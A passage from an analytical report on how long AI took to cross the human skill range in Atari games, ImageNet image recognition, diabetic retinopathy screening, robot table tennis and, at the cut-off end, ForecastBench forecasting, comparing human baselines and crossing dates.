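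No later work appears to report more than 24 broken records, although agents have kept improving and the tester scale is still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the tester's scores as fixed reference values. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested its agent, Wayfarer, on ten especially difficult games. Wayfarer did better than any earlier agent that learns from a single stream of play, with some of its largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The count of 24 may therefore understate what AI could do by late 2026 if a lab set out to break records.

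### A fair test or the best players

The tester baseline's advantage is that it compares human and program under similar conditions. DeepMind gave both the same emulator and the same information, and the tester's score is an average over many episodes, as an agent's score usually is. Badia and colleagues accept that the baseline may underestimate what people can do but still consider it a guide to "reasonable performance". The evidence supports that modest claim, but it is much harder to justify calling an agent superhuman for beating a tester who lost to the computer opponent at Tennis.

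World records come from people who chose a game, practised it for as long as they liked and submitted their best result. They show what skilled humans can achieve, which is why Fan and colleagues regard beating them as real superhuman performance. But a record is one person's best game, and researchers compare it with an agent's average. Suppose a player averages 10,000 points with a standard deviation of 3,000. The player's best score in a thousand games would be around 19,700. An agent of the same ability would average about half that, so Fan and colleagues would count it as failing to beat the record.

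World records can also be too easy to beat, because an obscure game may have almost no serious competitors while a famous one may have hundreds. Toromanoff and colleagues found no registered record for Tennis, Double Dunk or Elevator Action.

A better end point would be the performance of record-holders under the tester's conditions. Researchers could invite them to play 20 episodes on the emulator, with the same time limit as the agent, and compare the averages.

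### Dates for each end point

With 57 games, an end point has to specify how many of them AI must win as well as which human it must beat.

| Human score | Some games | About half | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 2015 or earlier | 2015 (DQN) | March 2020 (Agent57) |
| World record | 2017 or earlier (Rainbow, two games) | Not yet shown; 24 games by 2023 | Not yet shown |

We can't date when AI entered the human range on Atari games, because both scales set zero at the score of random play rather than that of a human beginner. Dating it would require scores from ordinary people in their first few minutes at each game. There is also no criterion for a typical expert, because neither baseline uses scores from people who play a game regularly without holding its record.

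The tester can serve as a substitute start point because they had only two hours of practice. AI passed the tester on about half the games in 2015, but by 2023 it had not been shown to pass the record on half of them. Judging by published results, AI therefore took at least eight years to cross the part of the range between the tester and the record. Calculating a full crossing time would require the date on which AI broke each record, including the 33 that LBC did not break.

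## Image recognition and eye disease, where no champion exists

Unlike Atari games, image recognition and the detection of disease in pictures of the eye have no lists of human high scores, so researchers who want to know when AI passed people at these tasks have to recruit people to compare it with. On the standard test of image recognition, AI took between one and six years to cross the human range, depending on which of seven people define its start and end points. In detecting eye disease, AI passed the average ophthalmologist in 2016, but a better program a year later still agreed with an expert panel less closely than the vote of three ophthalmologists did.

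### Five guesses per photograph

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people have sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, research teams competed on a part of it with 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of them matched the official label.

The extra guesses help when a photograph shows several things, but not always enough. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph labelled "picket fence" that also shows a groom, a suit, a bow tie, a gown and possibly a hoopskirt in front of the fence. A program that guessed those five things would get the photograph wrong.

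*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, reports the winning error rates up to 2014. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Year | Winning top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

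To find a beginner's level, AI Impacts had five people try the task, including its own researchers and some friends. They got between 74 and 89 per cent of the photographs right, with a median of 81 per cent, or an error of 19 per cent. The first program to beat that median was AlexNet, which won in 2012. AI Impacts gives AlexNet's error as 15.3 per cent, but that is for a version trained on extra data. The official entry's error was 16.4 per cent, which is still lower than the median volunteer's, so the date is still 2012.

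AlexNet was so far ahead of earlier programs that the exact start point of the human range hardly matters. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts notes that every other program from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least a quarter of the photographs. Any start point between 16.4 and 25.8 per cent error therefore means that AI entered the human range in 2012.

The date when programs overtook humans changes if the benchmark is the weakest or strongest volunteer. The weakest had an error of 26 per cent, which the 2011 winner beat by 0.2 percentage points. That margin is smaller than the rounding in the volunteer's score, and the organisers changed some categories between 2011 and 2012, so the date could be 2012. The strongest volunteer had an error of 11 per cent, which no program beat until 2014. The best program in 2013 had an error of 11.2 per cent, even with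 extra training data.

### Two trained annotators

The end point comes from an experiment by Russakovsky and colleagues, who call their two human labellers "expert annotators". The annotators chose up to five categories for each photograph from a searchable list with 13 example pictures per category. The first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error rate of 6.8 per cent on the same photographs. The second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0 per cent. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not thinking of the right category.

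AI Impacts used the better annotator, which puts the end of the human range in 2015. In February of that year, He and colleagues (2015) announced in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* what they believed was the first program to beat the annotator's 5.1 per cent error rate. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the program's error rate was 4.94 per cent. The lead is narrow, since the annotator labelled 1,500 photographs and sampling error alone could plausibly put their true rate anywhere from 4.0 to 6.2 per cent. However, GoogLeNet's earlier 6.7 per cent is above that whole interval and ResNet's 3.57 per cent, from later in 2015, is below it, so the 2015 date is safe for this annotator.

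Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated the error of an "optimistic" human. Both annotators had labelled 204 of the same photographs, and the researchers counted a photograph as correct if either annotator got it right. This gave an error of 2.4 per cent, which the winning program had beaten by 2017. The estimate overstates human skill, since the pair had up to ten guesses between them and nobody had to decide which annotator to believe.

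Each cell below gives the crossing time in years.

| Start point | Second annotator, 12.0% (2013) | First annotator, 5.1% (2015) | Either annotator, 2.4% (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest volunteer, 26% (2011) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Median volunteer, 19% (2012) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Strongest volunteer, 11% (2014) | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The number is negative because the strongest untrained volunteer made fewer mistakes than the second "expert", so AI passed the expert a year before it passed the volunteer. The two may have been about equal, since the expert labelled 258 photographs and their true error rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 16 per cent. The volunteers also had no time limit, so a patient one could spend a long time searching the categories.

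All these crossing times are rough because the contest took place once a year. If a program passed a level just after one contest, the results would not show it until the next. This delay matters little for chess, where the crossing took 49 years, but a great deal for crossings that took one or three years.

### The same 5.1 per cent as an average

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same 5.1 per cent error rate but calls it average human performance. It sets beginner level at around twice that rate and superhuman level at half of it. It dates the first attempt to 2010, beginner level to 2013, average human level to 2015 and superhuman level to 2017. AI therefore takes four years to go from beginner to superhuman, compared with three in AI Impacts' version, where 5.1 per cent is the top of the range.

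If "twice" is taken literally, the date for beginner level is a year too early. Twice 5.1 per cent is 10.2 per cent, and the best program of 2013 had an error of 11.2 per cent. The first winner below 10.2 per cent was in 2014, which shortens the time taken to cross the human range to three years. The two compilations then agree on the length, but only by coincidence, because one covers 2012 to 2015 and the other 2014 to 2017.

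Calling 5.1 per cent "average" is hard to defend. The median volunteer made almost four times as many mistakes, and the person behind the figure had practised first, which must have taken about eight hours at a photograph a minute. The levels at twice and half the error also don't describe anyone the researchers measured. They are easy to calculate for other tasks, but a slightly better human may be able to halve the error on one task while nobody can on another.

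If one program has an error of 5 per cent and another 2.5 per cent, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in ImageNet's labels. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each proposed label for 50,000 photographs, and 3,163 of the photographs, or 6 per cent, were left with no acceptable label. Part of the difference between the two programs may therefore reflect how well they reproduce doubtful labels.

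### How much effort the human makes

The first annotator was Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, who writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet". In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014), he argues that human accuracy lies on a curve rather than at a single point, and that people move along the curve by spending more time and effort. He predicted that people would soon need a lot of both to beat the best programs.

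The two annotators' results fit this view, since the one with five times as much practice made less than half as many mistakes. More practice might have helped Karpathy too, because about 24 per cent of his mistakes came from overlooking a category and 37 per cent from confusing similar ones, such as breeds of dog. GoogLeNet rarely confused similar categories, but about a fifth of its mistakes involved small or thin objects, which caused none of Karpathy's.

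Shankar and colleagues tested how well people could do with more effort. Five of the researchers trained for about two months on up to 3,000 photographs, with targeted exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects. They wrote a 400-page labelling guide and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. Each then labelled 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with one guess per photograph. The researchers accepted any label that applied, so naming the groom in front of the picket fence would have been correct.

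On this test, the five people scored from 91.9 to 97.3 per cent. Shankar and colleagues calculate that all five were 3 to 9 percentage points better than the programs of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared, so by this measure AI had not yet passed even the weakest of them. The best program in the study, from around 2020, scored 95.5 per cent, which the researchers consider level with the best human after allowing for sampling error.

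Ending the range with their best labeller instead of Karpathy would therefore move the end point from 2015 to about 2020. Counting from AI Impacts' start date of 2012, AI would then have taken about eight years to cross the range, but this figure combines results from two different tests. The volunteers had five guesses and had to match the official label, while the trained labellers had one guess and could give any correct label. Nobody has published a beginner's score on the newer test.

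The choice of photographs also matters. The same five people labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a set other researchers collected by closely following the original method. Their scores changed by at most one point, while the best program's score fell to 89.6 per cent, below all five people. On inanimate objects alone, the best human scored over 99 per cent on both sets, while the best program scored 95 per cent on the original set and 89 per cent on ImageNetV2. Without the dogs and other animals, AI would have reached the end of the range later.

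It has since become harder to count programs' mistakes. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the errors that the best models still made on ImageNet. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that nearly half of these errors were valid alternative labels, though human reviewers could easily recognise about 40 per cent as real mistakes.

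Kaiming He and colleagues themselves warned in 2015 that beating the human figure on this dataset did not mean that machines generally saw better than people.

### Eye disease and the average ophthalmologist

Labelling photographs for a contest is nobody's profession, but reading images of the eye is. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar causes at the back of the eye, and doctors diagnose it from photographs of the retina. Two numbers describe how well a person or program does this:

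sensitivity = diseased images flagged / all diseased images

specificity = healthy images cleared / all healthy images

A program usually gives each image a score and flags it if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, called an operating point.

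Johnson set the end point at the average performance of 14 ophthalmologists from several studies, which was 82 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The earliest program Johnson found, from 1996, had 88.4 per cent sensitivity and 83.5 per cent specificity. It was better than the average ophthalmologist at finding disease but worse at recognising healthy eyes, and Johnson describes this as just below expert level.

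The program that passed the benchmark came from Google. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes its training on about 128,000 images and reports two operating points, one for high specificity and one for high sensitivity. Johnson's page lists only the high-sensitivity point, with 97.5 per cent sensitivity and 93.4 per cent specificity, which is below the benchmark's specificity.

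At the high-specificity point, the program had a sensitivity of 90.3 per cent and a specificity of 98.1 per cent, better than the average ophthalmologist on both measures. On a second set of images, from French hospitals, it had 87.0 and 98.5 per cent, also better on both. Johnson's conclusion is therefore correct, although it doesn't follow from the numbers on the page.

The table converts these percentages into counts for 1,000 images, of which 80 show disease serious enough to refer, roughly the proportion in Google's main test.

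| Reader | Diseased images found (of 80) | False alarms (of 920) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ophthalmologist | 66 | 46 |
| 1996 program | 71 | 152 |
| Google 2016, high specificity | 72 | 17 |
| Google 2016, high sensitivity | 78 | 61 |

### Ten years or twenty

According to Johnson's page, AI took "about ten years" to go from just below expert level to slightly above it. The page dates these points to 1996 and 2016, so the evidence supports twenty years instead. Counting from a 2007 system on the page would give nine years, but that system scored 86 and 77 per cent, lower on both measures than the 1996 program.

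The page doesn't include a beginner's level. If the 1996 program really was the first, adding one would not lengthen the time AI took to cross the human range, because AI would have passed that level in the same year. AI would have taken twenty years to go from beginner to average ophthalmologist, and for most of that time it would have been just below the average ophthalmologist's level.

The 1996 score is probably why that history looks odd. Later systems did much worse on at least one measure. One in 2013, for example, had a sensitivity of 97 per cent but a specificity of 59 per cent. Programs are unlikely to have got worse for two decades, and the tests differed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for this disease, reports that the 1996 test used only 301 images and took one ophthalmologist's assessment as the correct answer. If the 1996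 program would have scored lower on Google's images, AI reached near-expert level after 1996, and the last part of its crossing of the human skill range was shorter than the score suggests.

Doctors without specialist training could provide a lower start point. The American Academy of Ophthalmology cites a study in which internists, diabetes doctors and medical residents had a 49 per cent error rate in diagnosing advanced retinopathy. Determining when AI passed that level would require testing the doctors and the early programs on the same images.

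The end point could also be set below or above the level of the average ophthalmologist. England's screening programme considers a human grader adequate if their sensitivity is above 85 per cent, and requires a specificity above 80 per cent. The first program, from 1996, met both conditions, so by this standard it had already left the human range, at least on its own small test.

At the other extreme, *Sensitivity and specificity of automated analysis of single-field non-mydriatic fundus photographs* cites a study in which ophthalmologists reached 96 and 98 per cent. Google's 2016 program did not match those figures at either operating point. The ophthalmologists read different images from the program, so this is only a rough sign that the best readers were still ahead.

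### Specialists, votes and panels

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires someone to decide which eyes are diseased. Gulshan and colleagues used the majority verdict of seven or eight ophthalmologists, chosen for giving consistent answers when shown the same image twice. On the main set, all eight agreed on only 19.6 per cent of the images that the majority thought needed referral.

The researchers then compared the program with the same ophthalmologists. This slightly favours the humans, because the verdict includes each one's own vote but not the program's. Even so, *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* (Peng and Gulshan, 2016) reports a combined score of 0.95 for the program, against 0.91 for the median ophthalmologist.

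*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study at Google, shows how much the end point depends on the choice of expert. Three retina specialists graded about 1,800 usable images separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images. The researchers scored all six doctors and an improved version of the program against the specialists' consensus.

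The last column gives weighted kappa, which measures agreement on a five-step severity scale and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ophthalmologists, individually | 75–76% | 98–99% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Three retina specialists, individually | 74–82% | 99% | 0.80–0.91 |
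| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |
| Majority of the specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Program | 97.1% | 92.3% | 0.84 |
| Panel after discussion | 100% by definition | 100% by definition | 1 by definition |

Measured by kappa, the 2017 program matched the best of the three ophthalmologists and outscored two of the three specialists, but it did not outscore the best specialist or either group's majority vote. AI had therefore reached the end of the human range if that end is a typical ophthalmologist, but not if it is the best specialist or a group vote.

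Voting helps because readers miss different cases. If three readers each spot a diseased eye with probability p, and their misses are independent, the majority spots it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The specialists' average sensitivity was 77 per cent. From this the formula gives 87 per cent for the group, and the measured figure was 88 per cent. The ophthalmologists averaged 75.5 per cent, which gives 85 per cent for the group, and the measured figure was 84 per cent. The close match suggests that these readers' misses were nearly independent. A group of ordinary experts can therefore be a harder end point than any one of its members, and larger groups could raise it further.

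An AI can't score higher than the panel's consensus on this test, because any disagreement with the panel counts as the AI's mistake, even if the panel is wrong. To find out whether an AI is more accurate than the panel, researchers would need evidence from outside the photographs, such as a three-dimensional scan of the retina or a record of which patients later lost their sight.

The choice of verdict also affected the 2016 program's score. Krause and colleagues measured how often the program ranked a random diseased image above a random healthy one. It did so 95.2 per cent of the time when the specialists' majority vote was used as the correct answer, and 94.2 per cent when the consensus was used. The improved program scored 98.6 per cent with both.

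### When AI is better on one measure and worse on the other

Requiring AI to beat people on both sensitivity and specificity at one operating point can give absurd results. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* compares the program EyeArt with doctors who dilated patients' pupils and examined their eyes directly. General ophthalmologists found only 35 of 170 diseased eyes (21 per cent) and wrongly flagged one of 608 healthy ones. EyeArt found 96 per cent of the diseased eyes, but it would not meet the requirement because its specificity, 86 per cent, was lower than theirs.

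Retina specialists in the study found 22 of 37 diseased eyes, or 59 per cent. They saw different patients from the general ophthalmologists, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap between the two groups. EyeArt again had much higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

A better test of crossing is to set the program's threshold so that its specificity equals the humans', then compare sensitivity. Gulshan and colleagues chose their high-specificity point roughly for this reason. Without such a match, the result depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a study of Indigenous Australians, found that a program had a sensitivity of 98.0 per cent and a specificity of 95.1 per cent, while a retina specialist had a sensitivity of 87.1 per cent and a specificity of 97.0 per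 cent. Most screening programmes would probably accept about two more false alarms per hundred healthy eyes to catch about eleven more cases per hundred diseased ones.

Large evaluations have the same difficulty with the reference verdict. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in London. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7 to 98.7 per cent, so at least one system fell below the English standard for human graders. False-alarm rates among people with no visible retinopathy ranged from 4.3 to 61.4 per cent.

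The correct answer in this evaluation was the screening programme's final human grade. More senior graders check every case in which the first grader sees disease, but only 10 per cent of the others, so when a first grader misses a case, the final grade is usually wrong too. Rudnicka and colleagues warn that this favours the first graders in any comparison with AI. For the most advanced form of the disease, first graders in two London programmes had a sensitivity of 96.4 per cent over several years, within the eight systems' range of 95.8 to 99.5 per cent.

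### Choosing whom to measure

Chess federations rate almost everyone who plays seriously, so the top of the rating list is close to the true human maximum. When researchers measure only a few people, the best score is a poor guide to that maximum. If they recruit n people at random and then add one more from the same pool, the newcomer has a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating all the others. That chance is one in three for the two ImageNet annotators and one in six for Shankar and colleagues' five labellers. A new recruit can raise the end point but never lower it, so a study with more people will tend to report a longer crossing.

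An average is more stable than a best score. If Johnson had added a fifteenth ophthalmologist with a sensitivity of 97 per cent, the average would have risen only from 82 to 83 per cent. A typical-expert criterion therefore suits these tasks better than a best-human one. The same reasoning favours medians, such as the crowd medians in forecasting studies.

Averaging can't correct for unusual recruits, however. Google invited its most consistent graders, and Shankar and colleagues labelled the photographs themselves because they found it hard to motivate anyone else to learn 1,000 categories. Working conditions can matter more than the choice of person. General ophthalmologists found about 75 per cent of diseased images when they graded photographs for Krause and colleagues, but only 21 per cent of diseased eyes when they examined patients in the EyeArt study. This gap is far larger than the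 one between ophthalmologists and retina specialists in the Krause study, so "the average ophthalmologist" is a usable end point only with a description of the examination.

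## Table tennis robots, from amateurs to ranked professionals

Public world rankings show how strong a robot's table tennis opponents are. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot played at the level of a keen amateur. By April 2026, Sony's robot Ace had beaten one woman ranked 26th in the world and another who had once ranked 5th. Whether AI has passed a "top-ten player" therefore depends on whether past rankings count and whether the men's or women's list is used, since Ace did much worse against men.

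### Google DeepMind's amateur

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) describe a factory robot arm on rails that let it move along and towards the table. To find opponents of different strengths, they had 59 volunteers play a professional coach, who sorted them into four skill groups. Of these volunteers, 29 then played three games each against the robot.

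| Group | Typical experience | Matches the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Less than a year, playing less than monthly | 7 of 7 |
| Intermediate | More than a year, playing at least weekly | 6 of 11 |
| Advanced | More than three years, with coaching | 0 of 5 |
| Advanced+ | Longer, with more tournaments | 0 of 6 |

The robot won 45 per cent of its matches. D'Ambrosio and colleagues call it an intermediate amateur because it won every match against lower-level players, about half against intermediate players and none against higher-level players.

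The robot's even odds against intermediate players came mostly from the first game of each match. It won all 11 first games but only 7 of the 22 games that followed. The researchers suggest that in the first game people were still getting used to the robot and the special paddle they had to use. In later games the better players found its weaknesses, especially against backspin. An intermediate player who had practised against the robot would probably have been favoured to win.

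The coach, who also refereed, moved four players up a group after watching them play the robot, three of them from beginner to intermediate. If those three had stayed in the beginner group, the robot could have won anywhere from 7 to 10 of its 10 matches against beginners. The researchers say the results show the same trends under the original grouping.

The rules also helped the robot. It could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could score until the robot had returned the ball. In a separate trial with five players, where the humans could win points with their serves, the robot beat only the beginner and lost to both intermediate players. Its amateur level therefore describes its rallying, and it was nearer to a beginner under rules closer to the full game.

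### Ace against elite players

Sony AI started work on its robot, Ace, in 2020. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Ace responds in about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite human players. DeepMind's robot had a delay of about 100 milliseconds.

Ace is also far better at handling spin, which makes the ball curve in the air and bounce unpredictably. DeepMind's robot returned about 60 per cent of balls with a topspin of 13 turns a second, and almost none with heavy backspin. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace returned more than 75 per cent of balls spinning at up to about 72 turns a second.

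In April 2025 Ace played seven people under official rules. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) explains that five were "elite" players, who had over ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. The other two, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, played in Japan's professional league. Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals but won one game.

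If Ace and the elite players had been evenly matched, Ace would have had a 50% chance of winning at least three of five matches, so the result doesn't show that Ace was stronger.

In December 2025, Ace played four new opponents, two elite players and two professionals. It beat both elite players and one of the professionals. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* names the professionals as Mayuka Taira and Kazuhiro Yoshimura. AI therefore reached professional level in April 2025 if winning one game is enough, and in December 2025 if it has to win a match.

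### Twelve cameras

Ace uses nine cameras around the court to locate the ball and three more to measure its spin. John Billingsley, who started the first robot table tennis contests in 1983, objects that a two-eyed human stands little chance against this equipment. He describes Sony's methods as "sledgehammer techniques" (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*).

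Michael Spranger, president of Sony AI, told O'Brien that a superhuman table tennis robot would be "very easy" to build, because a machine could fire the ball faster than anyone could return it. Sony instead tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of an athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week. This makes the contest fairer in movement but not in perception, so Ace's wins would not count if the crossing test required a robot to see only from its own side of the table.

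### Eight professionals in 2026

Between the April 2025 matches and the spring of 2026, Sony gave Ace a larger neural network, trained it on shots from stronger opponents, found better serves and fitted more powerful motors. Ace played eight more professionals between February and April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results, which the table below totals for each player. The ranks come from separate women's and men's singles lists.

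| Opponent | Best-ever rank | Rank in April 2026 | Ace's wins–losses | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | None | 3–0 | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | None | 5–1 | No |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 357 | 0–3 | No |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 193 | 2–0 | No |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 26 | 3–0 | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | None | 1–2 | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 223 | 1–1 | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 31 | 2–0 | Yes |

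Ace won 17 of the 24 matches and beat everyone except Ono at least once. Sony AI says Ace beat "seven ranked professionals", but three of the seven no longer had a world ranking. Players drop off the list when they stop entering international tournaments, so an unranked player may still be strong.

Sony ran 14 of the matches as internal assessments, without external umpires. The post says that licensed umpires officiated at every match, but a note under the results contradicts this. Ace won 10 of the 14 internal matches (71 per cent) and 7 of the 10 with external umpires (70 per cent), so there is no sign that the lack of external umpires helped it.

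Sony AI's April announcement said that Ace had played three new professional opponents in March and beaten each of them at least once, which fits Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi. The fuller results, published in June, show that Ace also lost three internal matches to Ono in March.

All the matches were best of three games, which makes an upset more likely than in a longer match. If a player has a chance g of winning each game, the chance of winning the match is

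g² + 2g²(1 − g).

The first term is the chance of winning in two games, and the second is the chance of winning in three. A player who wins 55 per cent of points wins about 68 per cent of games to 11, 76 per cent of best-of-three matches and 85 per cent of best-of-seven matches. A single win by Ace, such as the one over Igarashi, is therefore weak evidence that it was the better player.

The results against the two highest-ranked women are much stronger. Ace won all five matches against Kihara and Hirano and lost only one game. Against players of equal strength, it would do that well about once in 170 attempts.

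Players' unfamiliarity with Ace doesn't seem to explain many of its wins. If Sony AI lists the matches in the order of play, Ace won six of its eight first matches against these players and 11 of the 16 later ones. DeepMind's robot lost its advantage much faster.

### Men's and women's rankings

Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women but only 4 of 10 against men. Sony's claim that Ace can "consistently" outperform professionals holds for the women it played but not for the men.

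After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano estimated that it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She told Sony AI that Ace made no mistakes in a steady rally, but that a man with more power or a better serve could break through its defence.

Her estimate for men looks generous. None of the four men Ace played had ever ranked higher than 99th, and a player ranked 50th should usually beat such opponents. But the men's results depend heavily on Ono. Excluding his matches, Ace won four and lost three.

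Ono's match also shows that one opponent can be an unreliable test of a robot's level. He had the lowest ranking of the eight players in April 2026, and the lowest career-best ranking, yet Ace didn't win a game against him. Two weeks later, Ace beat Okano, who ranked more than 160 places higher, without losing a game. Sony AI doesn't explain the difference, but Ace may have improved between the two matches, or Ono's style may have worked well against a robot.

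An end point of "top-50 player" therefore has to specify the men's or the women's ranking. The two rankings have no common scale, so they don't show which rank among men corresponds to 26th among women. If the end point is the best human of either sex, Ace has to beat both the best man and the best woman.

### Which levels has Ace passed?

The table gives the date by which Ace had won at least one match against a player at each level.

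| End point | Women's ranking | Men's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | February 2026 (Nagao) | March 2026 (Okano) |
| Current top-30 player | March 2026 (Kihara) | Not yet shown |
| Former top-ten player | April 2026 (Hirano) | Not yet shown |
| Current top-ten player | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |
| Champion | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |

One of the professional dates should really be December 2025, when Ace beat either Taira or Yoshimura, but Sony's published accounts don't say which.

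"Professional" is the least precise of these end points. It covers both Ono, ranked 357th, and the world champion, just as it covered both AlphaStar's opponent in StarCraft II and the players far above him. Ace lost to professionals in April 2025 and was still losing to some a year later, so there is no single date on which it passed "the professionals".

Ace's strongest opponent was Kihara by current rank (26th) but Hirano by best-ever rank (5th). The results list only best-ever ranks, which makes the opponents look stronger than they were at the time. Kihara had fallen 13 places from her best rank, and Hirano had fallen 26.

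Hirano reached 5th place in July 2017, almost nine years before she played Ace. Ace's win over her in 2026 does not show that it could have beaten her at her peak or that it could beat the woman now ranked 5th. But Hirano also finished fifth in the singles at the 2024 Olympics, so her 31st place may understate her strength.

Beating a current top-ten woman remains a plausible next step for Ace, but the only evidence is Hirano's opinion after two matches. In April 2026 Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said in the company's account of the project that "some people are still better than this system". The later results fit that view. Sony AI found that Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals but can't match their highest spin.

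Sony does not appear to have reported any matches after April 2026. In August, AgiBot's humanoid robot Expedition A3 rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in Beijing. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes this as part of an opening-ceremony showcase and gives no score, so it isn't evidence that a robot has reached champion level. Only robots played in the table tennis tournament that followed. Zhang's *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (2026) reports that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0.

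### Crossing times from two robots

The measured time from amateur to ranked professional combines results from two robots. The table dates the intermediate amateur level to August 2024, when DeepMind published its results. All later dates are for Ace, and the last two end points refer to the women's ranking.

| Start point | Elite (April 2025) | Professional (December 2025) | Current top 30 (March 2026) | Former top ten (April 2026) |
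|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate amateur (August 2024) | 8 months | 16 months | 19 months | 20 months |
| Elite (April 2025) | – | 8 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| Professional (December 2025) | – | – | 3 months | 4 months |

The first eight months provide little evidence of how fast either robot improved. DeepMind used an off-the-shelf arm, while Sony built its own arm and developed special cameras, so part of the apparent progress comes from the difference in equipment. The second and third rows are more reliable evidence of improvement because both are for the same machine.

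Ace may also have passed the amateur level before DeepMind's robot did. A coach had been playing against it since late 2023, but Sony has not published the date it first beat amateurs. If that happened before August 2024, the crossing took longer than the first row suggests.

Requiring the official rules has the opposite effect. DeepMind's robot couldn't serve, so it never played a full game under those rules, and the first published results that qualify are Ace's, from April 2025. Amateur and elite level would then both date from that month, and the crossing from amateur level to that of a former top-ten woman would take 12 months.

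The date when robots reached the start of the human range is even less certain if the range starts with beginners. D'Ambrosio and colleagues know of no earlier robot that had played full competitive games against people it had not met before. Forpheus, a robot from Omron, could already keep up long rallies with skilled players, but its developers built it to help people practise, not to beat them. Between 1983, when the first contests were held, and 2024, a robot could have become able to beat a beginner without anyone testing it. The 20 months are therefore a lower limit on the time robots took to get from beginner level to the level of a former top-ten woman under DeepMind's rules, and the true time could be many years longer.

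## Forecasting, from the median member of the public to superforecasters

Researchers who compare AI with human forecasters usually pool many people's predictions. On the main benchmark, AI took about 22 months to get from the level of the public's pooled forecast to that of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The test for the end date is lenient, because it marks when AI and the superforecasters became too close to tell apart, and nobody has yet shown that AI is ahead overall.

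### Two groups of people and 200 questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark in which language models and people estimate the probability of future events. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so no model can have seen them in training. Half of the overall score comes from market questions, taken from websites where people bet on or predict events. One example is whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. The other half comes from data questions about published statistics, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent in a month.

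The benchmark uses the Brier score, a measure of squared error that the Rethink Priorities researcher also applied to the 2016 survey. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain an 80 per cent chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

Two groups of people answered 200 of the questions in July 2024. The researchers recruited 500 members of the public online, who each spent about an hour on 20 questions, so each question got 49 answers on average. They also recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and paid them a base of $1,000 each. This group gave about eight answers per question. The researchers scored each group's median answer to each question as if it came from one forecaster.

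| Forecaster, July 2024 | Data questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
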